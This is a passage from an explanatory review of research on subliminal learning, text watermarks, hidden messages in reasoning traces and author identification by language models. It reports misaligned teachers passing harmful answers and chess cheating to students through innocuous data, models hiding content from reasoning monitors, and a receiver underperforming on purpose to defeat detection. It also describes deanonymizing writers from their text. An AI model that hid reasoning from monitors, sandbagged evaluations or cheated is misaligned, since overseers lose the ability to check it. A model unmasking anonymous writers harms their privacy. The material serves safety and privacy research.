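Misalignment, a more worrying trait, passed in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that tended to give harmful answers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still produced harmful answers.

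Teachers could also pass on traits through computer code and step-by-step solutions to maths problems. The researchers kept only correct maths solutions whose reasoning looked harmless. A student trained on the misaligned teacher's solutions still became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not. The title of Live Science's article *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* comes from a student's reply to someone who was fed up with her husband.

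### Searching the numbers for owls

Cloud and colleagues looked for the trait in the data in three ways. They read many examples themselves and saw no sign of it. They asked language models to classify the data, but the models could not reliably detect the trait. They also put examples into a model's prompt, which did not reliably reveal the trait either. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) point out in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that this failed even with hundreds or thousands of examples. A model can thus acquire a trait by training on data even if it can't reliably detect the trait when it reads that data in a prompt.

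The numbers might still have a hidden meaning that a better reader could find. For example, a teacher that loves cats might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. But any capable model could learn an association like that, and most could not learn the teacher's trait from these numbers. Sequences from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed students based on GPT-4.1 nano but not students based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The exception among different models was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which affected each other, probably because OpenAI had built both from the same partly trained model.

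The signal consists of slight changes in which numbers the teacher writes, and these changes depend on the inner workings of one particular model. People can read every digit, whereas the pattern in CycleGAN's maps was too faint to see. Counting how often each number appears wouldn't capture all of the signal, because shuffling the numbers within each reply, which leaves those counts unchanged, destroys the effect.

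Much of the signal lies in a few tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) describes how Schrodi's group traced the effect to positions where teachers with different biases would write different tokens. Students trained only on those tokens still acquired the trait, and the effect weakened when the group left them out. The paper's own analysis compared how likely each token was with and without the owl instruction. On average, five tokens accounted for 67% of the total difference in a sequence.

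### The theorem and the digits

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why shared starting weights matter. Suppose that a teacher and a student start with identical weights and that training has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ_T. The student now takes one small training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs whatever, which moves its weights by Δ_S. The theorem says that this step can't take the student away from the teacher:

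Δ_S · Δ_T = η‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0.

The dot product on the left is positive when the two movements point in broadly the same direction and negative when they oppose each other. The middle expression is for the simple case in which the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. J describes how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly, so JΔ_T is the difference between the teacher's outputs and the student's. The student's weights are updated using the same J, with step size η, so the expression becomes a square, which can't be negative. If the student had started from different weights, its J would be different and the square would not appear.

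The theorem holds for any data, so filtering might fail even in principle. But if the teacher's change doesn't affect its outputs on the chosen inputs, the student doesn't change at all. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that the theorem covers only the student's first step and doesn't ensure that later steps go in the same direction. The theorem also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but in the owl experiment the teacher was the original model with an added instruction, so its weights were the same.

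An experiment with handwritten digits shows that the effect can survive many steps. The teacher network learned to recognise digits using ten outputs, one for each digit, and had three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and was trained only to match those three extra outputs on images of random noise. Cloud and colleagues found that the student learned to classify handwritten digits, although its training included no digit images or labels.

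### Steering vectors

Researchers proposed several explanations in 2026 for how this works in language models. One, in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), involves steering vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that can change a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. The paper proposes that the instruction to love owls acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar vector.

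If this account is correct, the effect should vanish without the vector. The team measured the average shift that a trait instruction caused in the teacher's activity, then removed that shift while the teacher generated numbers. Students trained on these numbers acquired almost none of the trait. In ordinary students, training had shifted the activity in nearly the same direction, and undoing this shift removed more than half of the trait.

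The account also predicts which traits will pass to the student. If adding the vector for an animal doesn't make a model name that animal, a student that learns the vector shouldn't name it either. Across 16 animals, the effect of adding the vector and the effect of training the student had a correlation of 0.75. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the model's answers, and the student didn't learn any of those preferences.

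To explain why traits rarely pass between different models, the team tested whether adding a vector to a model helped it predict numbers written under the same instruction. Vectors generally helped models predict their own numbers, but adding vectors to the model OLMo made its predictions of Qwen's numbers worse.

Blank and colleagues found that undoing the shift left part of the preference in place, and that adding the vector to an untrained model didn't fully reproduce it, so they don't claim that a single vector explains the whole preference.

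### Many small correlations

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, look at the probabilities of a model's replies instead of its internal activity. Their hypothesis, called log-linearity, is that

log P(r | s, p) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r),

where s is the system prompt, p the request and r the reply. The formula says that one vector can represent the instruction and another the request and reply, and that multiplying the two gives the logarithm of the reply's probability. The vectors have roughly 10,000 entries, far fewer than would be needed if every instruction affected every reply in its own way.

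Syla and Li (2026) work through the owl case in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, their notes on a lecture by one of the paper's authors. The instruction to love owls shifts φ in a fixed direction, which makes some number sequences slightly more likely and others slightly less. The teacher tends to write the more likely ones, so each sequence aligns slightly with the owl direction, and training on thousands of them shifts the student in that direction too. The small differences add up, as in the 10,000-pixel example.

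If this is right, ordinary data should contain weak correlations with many traits, and different models should share some of them. Hidden effects then shouldn't require a teacher model that writes special data. Aden-Ali and colleagues tested this by choosing examples from an existing dataset of people's preferences between two replies. Models trained on the chosen examples acquired the intended trait, such as answering in a language that didn't appear in the data. According to the abstract of *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, the same examples worked on models with different architectures.

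### Accidental connections

Hadley and Gultepe argue that the link between owls and particular numbers is an accident of the model's weights, not something the model learned about owls. To test this, they added random noise to the original model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken a link that depends on meaning but strengthen one that depends on accidental connections, because it adds more of them. The shift in preferences grew by a factor of 1.9 in Google's Gemma and 1.3 in Meta's Llama.

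This is suggestive, but they ran only one version of the test and acknowledge it doesn't show that noise drives the effect in unaltered models. The added noise may also have made the models easier to change by any kind of training.

Long and Paulo (2026) provide independent support in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*. They found that the numbers that affect a preference differ between models, even those trained by the same recipe but with a different random initialization or data order. If the link came from what people write about owls, it should vary less between models.

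Zhao and Zhong (2026) present contrary evidence in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*. They measured how much each student's training raised the probability of 30 possible answers, not just the teacher's favourite. When the teacher favoured emerald, the probability of green could rise more than that of emerald. The teacher's own trait gained most in only about 25% of 900 combinations of teacher and setting, although chance would give about 3%. In all 30 settings, related traits gained more on average than unrelated ones.

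Hadley and Gultepe had reasoned that if the links between traits and numbers are accidental, a teacher model that loves tigers and one that loves lions won't necessarily produce similar numbers. Zhao and Zhong found that related traits do tend to change a model's numbers in similar ways. The two claims may still be compatible. A model could represent emerald and green similarly because their meanings are close, even if the link between that representation and particular numbers is accidental.

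### Where the explanations conflict

Blank's and Hadley's teams disagree about what the student learns. Hadley and Gultepe used an instruction to give some teachers a preference and a steering vector to give it to others. Students of the steered teachers copied the vector at the same layer of the network where the researchers had applied it. Students of the instructed teachers acquired the preference just as well but did not show this pattern.

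The results may conflict partly because the teams derived their vectors differently. Blank's team used the teacher's instruction itself, whereas Hadley and Gultepe used requests to talk about each animal, so a student could match one vector and not the other. But Hadley and Gultepe also trained a steering vector directly on the instructed teachers' numbers, and it did not reliably produce the preference. That result is harder to reconcile with Blank's account, though they tried the vector at only one layer of each model, and the two teams mostly used different models.

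Blank and colleagues, who explain transfer by steering vectors, expect little of it between unrelated models because each model has its own internal directions. Aden-Ali and colleagues, who explain it by log-linearity, expect some because models share much of the structure that links instructions to replies. Each expectation fits the group's own data, perhaps because number sequences carry mainly the quirks of one model, while ordinary text also carries correlations that most models learn.

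### A fragile effect

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on fine-tuning with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. In their experiments, the effect varied with the size of the addition and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank's team also saw no transfer when it trained all the weights of three models.

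*Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes this, reporting that the effect occurs with additions of any size, given suitable training. It also describes a setting with ordinary preference data where larger additions led to more transfer, the opposite of the trend with numbers. The original GPT-4.1 results don't settle the question, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The effect would matter even if it were limited to LoRA, which developers use widely.

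Results also vary between laboratories. With the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Nief's team found no transfer, whereas Hadley and Gultepe's student models named the target animal almost every time. The details of training evidently matter a lot, so a null result in one laboratory is weak evidence of what another will find.

A student may also fail to learn a trait that the data contain. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) recovered the teacher's favourite animal from number sequences that had barely changed the Llama students trained on them. Training on the same numbers with other methods then produced the preference.

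### Abilities as well as preferences

The student in the original experiment showed no new ability, since a simple instruction can make a model say that it loves owls. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a student could acquire an ability that it lacked. The researchers created a small network that turned four numbers into four others, and trained a teacher to predict its outputs. The network's weights were random, so no model could have been trained on this task before. The teacher then wrote lists of words and answers to everyday requests, and the researchers filtered out anything that contained digits or words related to the task.

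The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula. Before training, the model gave an answer in the right format only 0.1% of the time. Two other random networks gave similar but weaker results.

The student that succeeded had learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to possible next tokens, which carry much more information than the text. A student trained on the text alone learned the answer format but explained none of the variation. The experiment therefore doesn't show that someone with only a model's writing could copy an ability like this.

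Training on text was enough to improve an ability the model already had. The original model counted the letters in a list of words correctly 27% of the time. After training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated requests, it was right 44% of the time, or 60% in another version of the experiment. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same requests stayed at 27%.

Conditional behaviour can also pass from teacher to student. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained on number sequences, answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with a man's name or no name. Another teacher cheated in a computer chess game that it could not win fairly. Its student tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the untrained model and at most 7% for students of control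 teachers. In both experiments, the student again learned from the teacher's probabilities.

The team also tested the steering-vector account by searching directly for the vector that best improved an untrained model's predictions of the random network. With this vector, the model predicted as well as the student on inputs like those in the teacher's training, but its predictions explained only 11% of the variation on inputs outside that range, compared with 29% for the student's. A single vector at one layer therefore can't reproduce everything the student learned.

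### Unrelated models

Traits can sometimes pass between models that don't share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes how ordinary-looking text passed positive sentiment about Catholicism, New York City or Stalin between different families of models. Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary preference data, using one small model to choose the examples. They trained five models on those examples, four of which were unrelated to the small model. All five became more likely to flatter users or give harmful answers, depending on the trait.

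For traits passed through number sequences, it still seems to matter greatly whether the two models share a base model. Ordinary text can carry a trait in more ways, including slight differences in tone or emphasis that any model could learn. A careful reader might eventually notice some of these differences, so transfer between unrelated models through such text isn't necessarily evidence of a signal that people can't perceive.

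### What an audit can catch

Hu and colleagues developed a way to find a trait in data before anyone trains a model on it. If a model wrote the data under some instruction, then on average no other instruction makes the data more likely. An auditor can therefore search for the instruction under which the original model best predicts the data, then read that instruction to identify the trait.

The method first finds a list of numbers that works like an instruction, then asks the model to put it into words and keeps the wordings that best predict the data. In 20 runs on number sequences from teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, the method named the right animal 18 times. An earlier method of the same kind did so 7 times, and other standard search methods never did. The model gave each token of the data a typical probability of about 60% under its default instruction,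 65% under the recovered instructions and 66% under the true ones. A reader can't see these small differences, but they add up over 10,000 sequences.

When the team mixed unrelated numbers into the data, the method generally named the animal whenever the mixture still changed the student. For the preference data, at least one of three searches produced a revealing instruction for almost every model, while random examples nearly always led to generic ones. Details in the instructions can be misleading. For example, one instruction recovered from data that encouraged flattery contained a promise to give only compliments, followed by an unrelated warning about carbohydrates.

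The method was much less reliable when a steering vector had created the teacher's trait. It also describes the data as an instruction, and an instruction may not be able to convey some abilities. Dubiński's team found no instruction that let an untrained model count letters or predict the random network as well as the students did. An auditor searching for instructions could easily miss such an ability.

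Testing the student's behaviour can reveal a trait if the tester asks the right question in the right conditions. One of Nief's students named the wolf as its favourite animal 50% of the time with the system prompt used in its training, but 13% without it. Testers who left out the prompt would have missed most of the effect. A test without women's names would not detect the behaviour of the student that switched to French.

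Inspecting the model's internal activity gives mixed results. Hadley and Gultepe cite Minder and colleagues, who found the trait by comparing a student's activity before and after training. In Hadley and Gultepe's own comparison, the changes in steered students corresponded to words such as "cats", while those in instructed students mostly corresponded to unrelated words. They also examined how training on the data would change the original model's activity. This revealed nothing for instructed teachers. For steered teachers, it pointed weakly towards the right animal, but they could tell only because they already knew which directions to check.

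Safety evaluations may also need to examine where models and their training data came from, according to Cloud and colleagues, quoted in Live Science. With records of these origins, a developer could check whether the model that generated the data shares a base model with the student, which is when number sequences carry the greatest risk. The records offer less reassurance about ordinary text, which can pass traits between unrelated models.

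## Hidden content in text written by language models

The number sequences in subliminal learning carried a signal that nobody had added on purpose. Some companies deliberately add a signal to the text their models write, so that software can recognise the text later. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) calls this a watermark, a pattern that people can't perceive but an algorithm can detect.

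### How a slight preference adds up

A language model writes one token at a time, and at many points several tokens would work equally well. A watermark slightly biases the choice among them.

Suppose that a secret key puts half of all words on a list, and that the model leans towards listed words whenever it has a choice. In practice the list usually changes with the preceding words, so that no single word turns up suspiciously often. People who don't have the key will use listed words about half the time. In a passage of 200 words we would expect 100 listed words, and if each word is like an independent coin toss, the standard deviation is

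√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.1.

A passage with 130 listed words has 30 more than expected, or 30/7.1 ≈ 4.2 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce that many in about one passage in 75,000.

Readers notice nothing because every word fits its sentence. Even someone with the list would learn little from one sentence. If 13 of its 20 words were listed, the proportion would be the same 65%, but chance produces a result at least that high about 13% of the time. At a fixed proportion, the number of standard deviations above chance grows with the square root of the length, so it doubles when the passage is four times as long.

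*A Watermark for Large Language Models* reports detecting its watermark in as few as 25 tokens. Detection in so short a text requires a much stronger preference for words on the list. In the toy example, 23 of 25 words would have to be on the list to reach 4.2 standard deviations, so the model would often have to choose a listed word over a better one.

### Google's watermark

Google DeepMind described its watermarking method, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* in October 2024. The method chooses each word through a tournament. *Google now adds watermarks to all its AI-generated content*, in Science News Explores, illustrates this with the prompt "my favorite tropical fruit is". Likely words such as "mango" and "banana" get many places in the tournament, while the less likely "lychee" gets only one or two. A secret key gives each word a score, the word with the higher score wins each match, and the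 overall winner goes into the text. Anyone with the key can later recalculate the scores, which are unusually high in watermarked text.

The method works only when the model has more than one plausible next word, as a simplified version shows. Suppose a single match decides between two randomly drawn candidates, and the key gives each word a score of 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the candidates are different words, the winner scores 1 three-quarters of the time, because it scores 0 only when both words do. If the same word is drawn twice, the winner scores 1 half the time, as in ordinary text.

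When two words are equally likely, the draws differ half the time, so in 62.5% of cases the winner has a score of 1. A text made up of such choices would need about 290 words to reach 4.2 standard deviations. If one word has a probability of 90% and the other 10%, the share drops to 54.5% and the text would need about 2,200 words. The real method uses several rounds to get more evidence from each word, but it also gets none when only one word is possible.

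Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) reports that the text watermark works best on long, varied replies such as essays, and less well on answers to factual questions such as the capital of France. The watermark usually survives if someone crops the text, changes a few words or paraphrases it mildly, but thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence.

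Google's researchers tested whether the watermark made replies worse by having Gemini, the company's chatbot, randomly add it to some replies to real users and not to others. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024), the team analysed about 20 million replies using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratings did not differ significantly between replies with and without the watermark. According to Science News Explores, a small group of people also compared replies side by side for qualities such as helpfulness and grammar, again with no significant difference.

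This is good evidence that the watermark does little harm to quality. It is only indirect evidence that people can't perceive the watermark, because the users and raters were judging quality, not trying to identify the watermarked reply as they would in a forced-choice test.

Statistical tests can find such a watermark even without the key, given enough replies. In *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024), outside researchers added SynthID-Text to an open Google model and detected it there. They found no sign of it in replies from Gemini 1.5 Flash's developer interface, which agrees with Google's account of where it uses the watermark.

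Outsiders are less able to check how well the detector works on Gemini's own text. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) explains that Google's service gave a yes-or-no answer without a confidence score, so the paper's tests had to use the open-source version on another model.

A watermark detector can flag text that a person wrote. If a university flagged every 200-word passage with at least 130 listed words, it would wrongly flag about 13 of every million passages written by people. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Axios that teachers who use watermarks will have to think about such probabilities "in a sophisticated way". A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because the text may come from a model without a watermark. A *Nature* editorial quoted by Columbia Journalism Review warned that a determined person could remove a watermark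 fairly easily.

The Decoder reports that Google began watermarking text in the Gemini app and website in May 2024 and later released the method to other developers on GitHub and Hugging Face. SynthID still marked text, among other media, in September 2026, according to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026). In October 2026, Google opened a public detection service. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) presents the service as a way to identify content made with AI tools from Google or its partners. *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) describes it as a detector for images and videos.

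### Messages that nobody announced

Unlike someone checking for a watermark, an evaluator who suspects a model of hiding messages has no key and does not know what pattern to expect. Hidden messages matter because developers often monitor a model's reasoning trace, the text it writes while working through a problem, for signs of bad behaviour. If a trace could carry content that only the model can use, a monitor could miss that content even after reading the whole trace.

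Published evaluations suggest that models' ability to hide content in text was limited. In 2025, *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* found that the frontier models it tested could not hide even short messages from a monitor under ordinary conditions. In 2026, *NEST* found that none of 34 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, could reliably reason in secret within text about something else. Newer models may do better. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

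The older definitions of steganography compare two sources of text, one innocent and one with hidden messages. The more alike they are, the better hidden the messages. One way to measure the difference is the total variation distance, TV, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of texts. If a detector sees equal numbers of texts from each source, the best accuracy it can possibly reach is

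(1 + TV)/2.

If the total variation distance (TV) between the two sources is 0.1, even the best possible detector is right only 55% of the time. If the sources are identical, TV is 0 and no detector can do better than guessing.

To use this definition, an evaluator needs a sample with no hidden content. That may be easy to get for photographs or ordinary emails. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that the requirement is circular for reasoning traces, because the evaluator would first have to know which traces contain nothing hidden. Traces from another model are a poor substitute, since models differ a lot in how they normally reason.

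Evaluators have often looked for text that seems suspicious or illegible, but this approach can miss hidden content that looks ordinary and flag strange text that is harmless. OpenAI's o3 sometimes used words oddly in its reasoning, and nobody could tell whether the words had a private meaning or were a by-product of training.

### Comparing two readers

Anwar and colleagues propose to measure what a text enables its readers to do. A hidden message normally has a purpose, so it should help a reader who can decode it (the "receiver") more than one who can't (the "sentinel"). The sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability to the receiver. When the concern is hidden reasoning, the receiver is the model that wrote the reasoning trace.

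The evaluator chooses a task with known right answers and gives it to both readers, with and without the text. For each reader,

gain = best score with the text − best score without it.

The steganographic gap is then

gap = receiver's gain − sentinel's gain.

A positive gap means that the text contains something useful that the receiver can use and the sentinel can't. Dividing by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap, the share of the text's usefulness that the sentinel misses:

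normalised gap = 1 − (sentinel's gain / receiver's gain).

In one of the team's experiments, models tracked a coin through a series of flips. The receiver's own reasoning raised its accuracy by 52 percentage points. A sentinel that shared some of the receiver's private conventions gained 37 points from the same text, so the normalised gap was 1 − 37/52, or 0.29. The gap was 0.92 with a sentinel that shared none of these conventions, and about zero when the receiver and the sentinel were the same model.

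The measure also gave sensible results in other experiments. On maths and general-knowledge questions, the normalised gap rose from 0 to 1 as the team made more of the reasoning unreadable to the sentinel. The gap shrank when the sentinel had longer to think, and its notes showed that it was working out more of the hidden content.

In another experiment, a model's summaries of loan applications conveyed the right decision in a way any capable reader could pick up. Both readers reached about 88% accuracy, and the gap between them was not positive. The measure therefore doesn't count every indirect hint as steganography.

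The team planted the hidden content in all these experiments, because current models are not good at hiding content themselves. The results show that the gap responds to hidden content that an evaluator already knows is there. They are weaker evidence that the gap would reveal a private code that a model had developed unprompted.

Anwar and colleagues examined how Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 for hidden reasoning. Anthropic had another model paraphrase the reasoning, which should remove anything hidden in the wording. Anthropic then trained one copy of an earlier version of the model on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrases. If both copies performed equally well, any hidden content was probably not important to the model's performance.

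This conclusion depends on the paraphrasing having removed the hidden content. Anwar and colleagues tried two ways of paraphrasing on six kinds of planted content. After the lighter one, the receiver could still read most or all of the content for five of the six kinds. The heavier one removed more, but in 12% to 24% of the summaries it changed important facts, for example by turning annual expenses into monthly ones. So a difference between the two trained copies could come from the changed facts, and finding no difference could mean that the hidden content had survived. The steganographic gap was positive for all six kinds. But the team tested only the paraphrasing step, so the comparison doesn't show how often Anthropic's full procedure would go wrong.

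### Where the measure can fail

A gap between the receiver and the sentinel can appear without any hidden message if the sentinel is less capable. Anwar and colleagues give an example in which the right answer is 0 or 1 and the text states it with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1. A receiver that answers 1 whenever the stated number is above 0.5 is right 69% of the time. A sentinel that always answers 1 is right half the time, so the gap is 19 percentage points.

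The team suggests comparing several sentinels of different strengths. If the gap persists with the strongest sentinel, a hidden message becomes more likely. This check will be hardest for the most advanced models, because there may be no trusted model of equal ability.

Poor elicitation causes similar errors. The measured gap is too large if the evaluator underestimates what the sentinel can get from the text, and too small if the evaluator underestimates what the receiver can get. In one test on loan decisions, the sentinel was right only 48% of the time on summaries written in an unfamiliar style, but 65% of the time when it first rewrote them in its own style. The receiver got every decision right, so the rewriting cut the gap from 52 points to 35.

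A receiver might also do badly on purpose to make the gap disappear. Anwar and colleagues think this is harder than in an ordinary test, because the model would have to match the score of a sentinel it may know nothing about. They have not tested this argument on a model that tries to do so.

The most serious limitation is that the evaluator has to choose the right task. In one experiment, the team used the same partly unreadable traces for two tasks. The gap was near zero when the readers had to solve the original problem, because the numbers were still legible. It was large when they had to say whether the trace mentioned being under evaluation. An evaluator who had tried only the original problem would have concluded that the traces contained no hidden content.

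Anwar and colleagues prove that no finite list of tasks can solve this completely, because for any such list, some hidden message produces a gap only on tasks outside the list. Adding tasks can only reduce the number of undetected messages, so a longer list is still better. The measure can also miss information that becomes useful only after the test or in circumstances it leaves out.

The new definition can miss watermarks. A watermark identifies the model that wrote a text, which doesn't help anyone solve a maths problem or judge a loan, so the gap on those tasks is zero. If the task were to detect the watermark, the key would give the receiver a large advantage. But to score the answers, the evaluator would need texts known to have no watermark, and the new definition was meant to work without such a sample of innocent text. The definition would probably also miss the number sequences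 in subliminal learning, since models that only read them in a prompt could not reliably identify the trait.

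## Recognising authors and their traits from ordinary writing

People's writing also reveals things they did not mean to share. Their vocabulary, spelling and choice of subjects offer clues to who they are. Most readers can see every word but miss most of these clues, while general-purpose language models pick up many of them without special training. Some users call this ability "truesight", and the essay *Truesight* explains it by the way models learn. A language model is trained to predict the next token, and knowing who is writing helps it do that, so training rewards it for working out as much as it can about the writer.

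*A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (Stropkay, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found support for this in a much smaller model. GPT-2 trained from scratch on one author's works predicted new text by that author better than text by other authors. Some of that advantage could come from the author's favourite subjects rather than style.

### Traits inferred from Reddit comments

In an early systematic study, *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight traits, such as age, sex, income and location, rather than the users' names. The best model, GPT-4, matched the reference labels with its first guess 85.5% of the time, ranging from 98% for sex to 62.5% for income.

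The clues were often small. For example, someone who complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work probably lives in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from 86% to 55% after a commercial tool removed place names and other explicit details from the comments. The team found almost no sign that the models had memorised the comments.

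These reference labels were inferences, unlike the sex recorded in a patient's file. Members of the team spent about 112 hours reading the comments and writing down whatever traits they could work out. They could see which forum each comment came from and use a search engine for the hardest cases, while the models saw only the comments. The team kept the 1,066 labels it was reasonably sure of, about a quarter of the possible combinations of user and trait.

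The 85.5% therefore measures agreement with human labellers in cases where they could find an answer. If GPT-4 had inferred a trait from a cue the labellers missed, no label would have confirmed it. The study could show that a model matches a patient human reader, but not that it detects more. Much of the result is about speed and cost. The team estimated that the models were 240 times faster than people, at a hundredth of the cost.

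Newer models may need much less text. A commenter on *claude knows who you are* mentions an example from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model recognised a native Russian speaker from six bland words of English. One chosen example doesn't show how often the model gets this right.

### An ability that users noticed

Users also found that models could name the writer. The journalist Kelsey Piper tests each new model on her unpublished drafts and describes the results in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of a column about a television series. It also named her from a school progress report, a film review, part of a fantasy novel and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. ChatGPT named her from two of the five texts.

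A chatbot might identify an author from account details rather than from the writing. Piper got the same result on a friend's computer and through the developer interface, neither of which gave the model her account details. But account settings did affect the answers one of her readers got. Claude at first gave him the names of other writers, and he realised that most of them came from a list in his settings. After he deleted the list, Claude named Piper.

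Another reader suggested that Claude had learned that Piper plays this guessing game, and so named her whenever anyone asked. That could explain why it named her when she showed it a friend's messages, but it doesn't explain other writers' results well. FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) describes a similar test by the columnist Megan McArdle, whom Claude identified from 1,132 words of an unpublished science-fiction novel. It needed fewer words to identify her from a eulogy for her mother, with the most specific biographical details removed.

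These tests involve a few prolific writers, and people are more likely to publish a striking success than a failure. Piper did report that Claude could not identify friends of hers who had published little, although it sometimes named other people in the same circle.

### Fifteen thousand unpublished reviews

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested this ability on a large scale. Their main collection was 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers had written anonymously for the machine-learning conference ICML 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. Only one member of the team, who had helped run the conference, handled them.

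The models saw one review at a time, with no web search and no list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 49%, Gemini 4 Argon 38%, GPT-6.1 Sol 22% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5%. These figures count names with small differences, such as an abbreviated first name, as correct. Fable 5.2 scored 50% with exact matching.

The model did less well on recent public texts, where it was right 27% of the time, but its stated confidence was a good guide to which answers were right. It reported at least 25% confidence for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right, making up about four-fifths of all its correct answers. Only 0.3% of all its answers named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more.

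Some of the data support Mills's argument in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous* that most people have little to fear. Fable 5.2 identified only 4% of stories by writers with no profile on the book site Goodreads, but every story by writers with more than 10,000 ratings there. However, a person can be recognisable without being famous. On Reddit, the model gave the right username for 31% of 1,258 comments. The figure was 69% for users with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the previous year, compared with 2% for those with none. A username can lead to everything else the person has posted under it, even though it is not their real name.

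The group of recognisable writers is also growing. Opus 5.5, released less than two months before Fable 5.2, identified the writer of only 17% of the same Reddit comments.

### Style, memory and subject matter

A model could name an author because it remembers the text, knows who writes about that subject, or recognises how the person writes. The models could not have seen the unpublished reviews with a name attached, so they cannot have identified those reviewers by remembering the text. But a model still has to know the author from other writing. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 how familiar it was with each reviewer's name, and found that it had identified 76% of the reviews by people it said it knew well and none by those it said it didn't know.

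Subject matter is harder to separate from style. For example, in a collection of 1,559 published reviews, Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer in 80% of the reviews that cited the reviewer's own papers and 17% of the rest.

The team also tested what Opus 5.5 could do with only a paper's topic. For each of 34 new papers on language technology, it asked the model to name two researchers who work on the problem. The model named one of the paper's authors in 4 cases when given five keywords, and in 18 when given the title and abstract. When it saw the full text and had to say who wrote it, it succeeded in 26. The full text clearly helps, but it adds methods, datasets and citations as well as more of the authors' prose.

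Rewording separates the two better. The team had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to disguise the style while keeping the content, and then asked models to name the authors again:

| Texts | Model naming the author | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished reviews by six researchers | Opus 5.5 and Argon | 41% | 15% |
| Published reviews | Opus 5.5 and Argon | 21–24% | 15% |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 17% | 10% |
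| Stories | Argon | 19% | 16% |
| Papers | Opus 5.5 | 35% | 31% |

After rewording, the models lost almost two-thirds of their accuracy on the unpublished reviews but only about a tenth on papers, so wording seems to matter a great deal in reviews. Opus 5.5 named an author for only about a third of the papers, but it still succeeded on most of those after rewording, so it probably relied mainly on content. Rewording does not separate wording from content exactly, because it can also blur revealing details and may leave some habits intact, such as the order in which a reviewer raises objections. The largest drop is also based on just six people.

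The models' own explanations don't establish how they reached their answers. Piper found many of them absurd. ChatGPT, for instance, said that her college essay was clearly by someone who would go on to explain complex policy ideas. In Desai's study, a model with web search found support for 96% of the checkable claims in the explanations, but this doesn't show that those claims were the reasons for the answers.

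Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, relied mainly on content. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from 338 accounts on the forum Hacker News, then had a model search the web for the people behind them. The model identified 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. This cost $1 to $4 per account. The team knew the right answers because all these users had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. People who try to stay anonymous would probably be harder to find.

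The same team also examined interviews with scientists whose names the publisher had withheld. The model appeared to identify nine of the 33 who had discussed their past research, but the researchers could check these matches only by hand. They say the model used the same clues a skilled investigator would, so here too the main change is in how much work identification takes.

We know less about how well a person could recognise the author of one of the unpublished reviews. An editor who has read dozens of a colleague's reports may well recognise the next one. Desai's study compared models with each other, not with people, so it doesn't show that the models detect anything in a text that such an editor would miss. Their advantage may be that they were trained on writing by thousands of researchers, more than any one person knows well enough to recognise.

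### Base models and chat models

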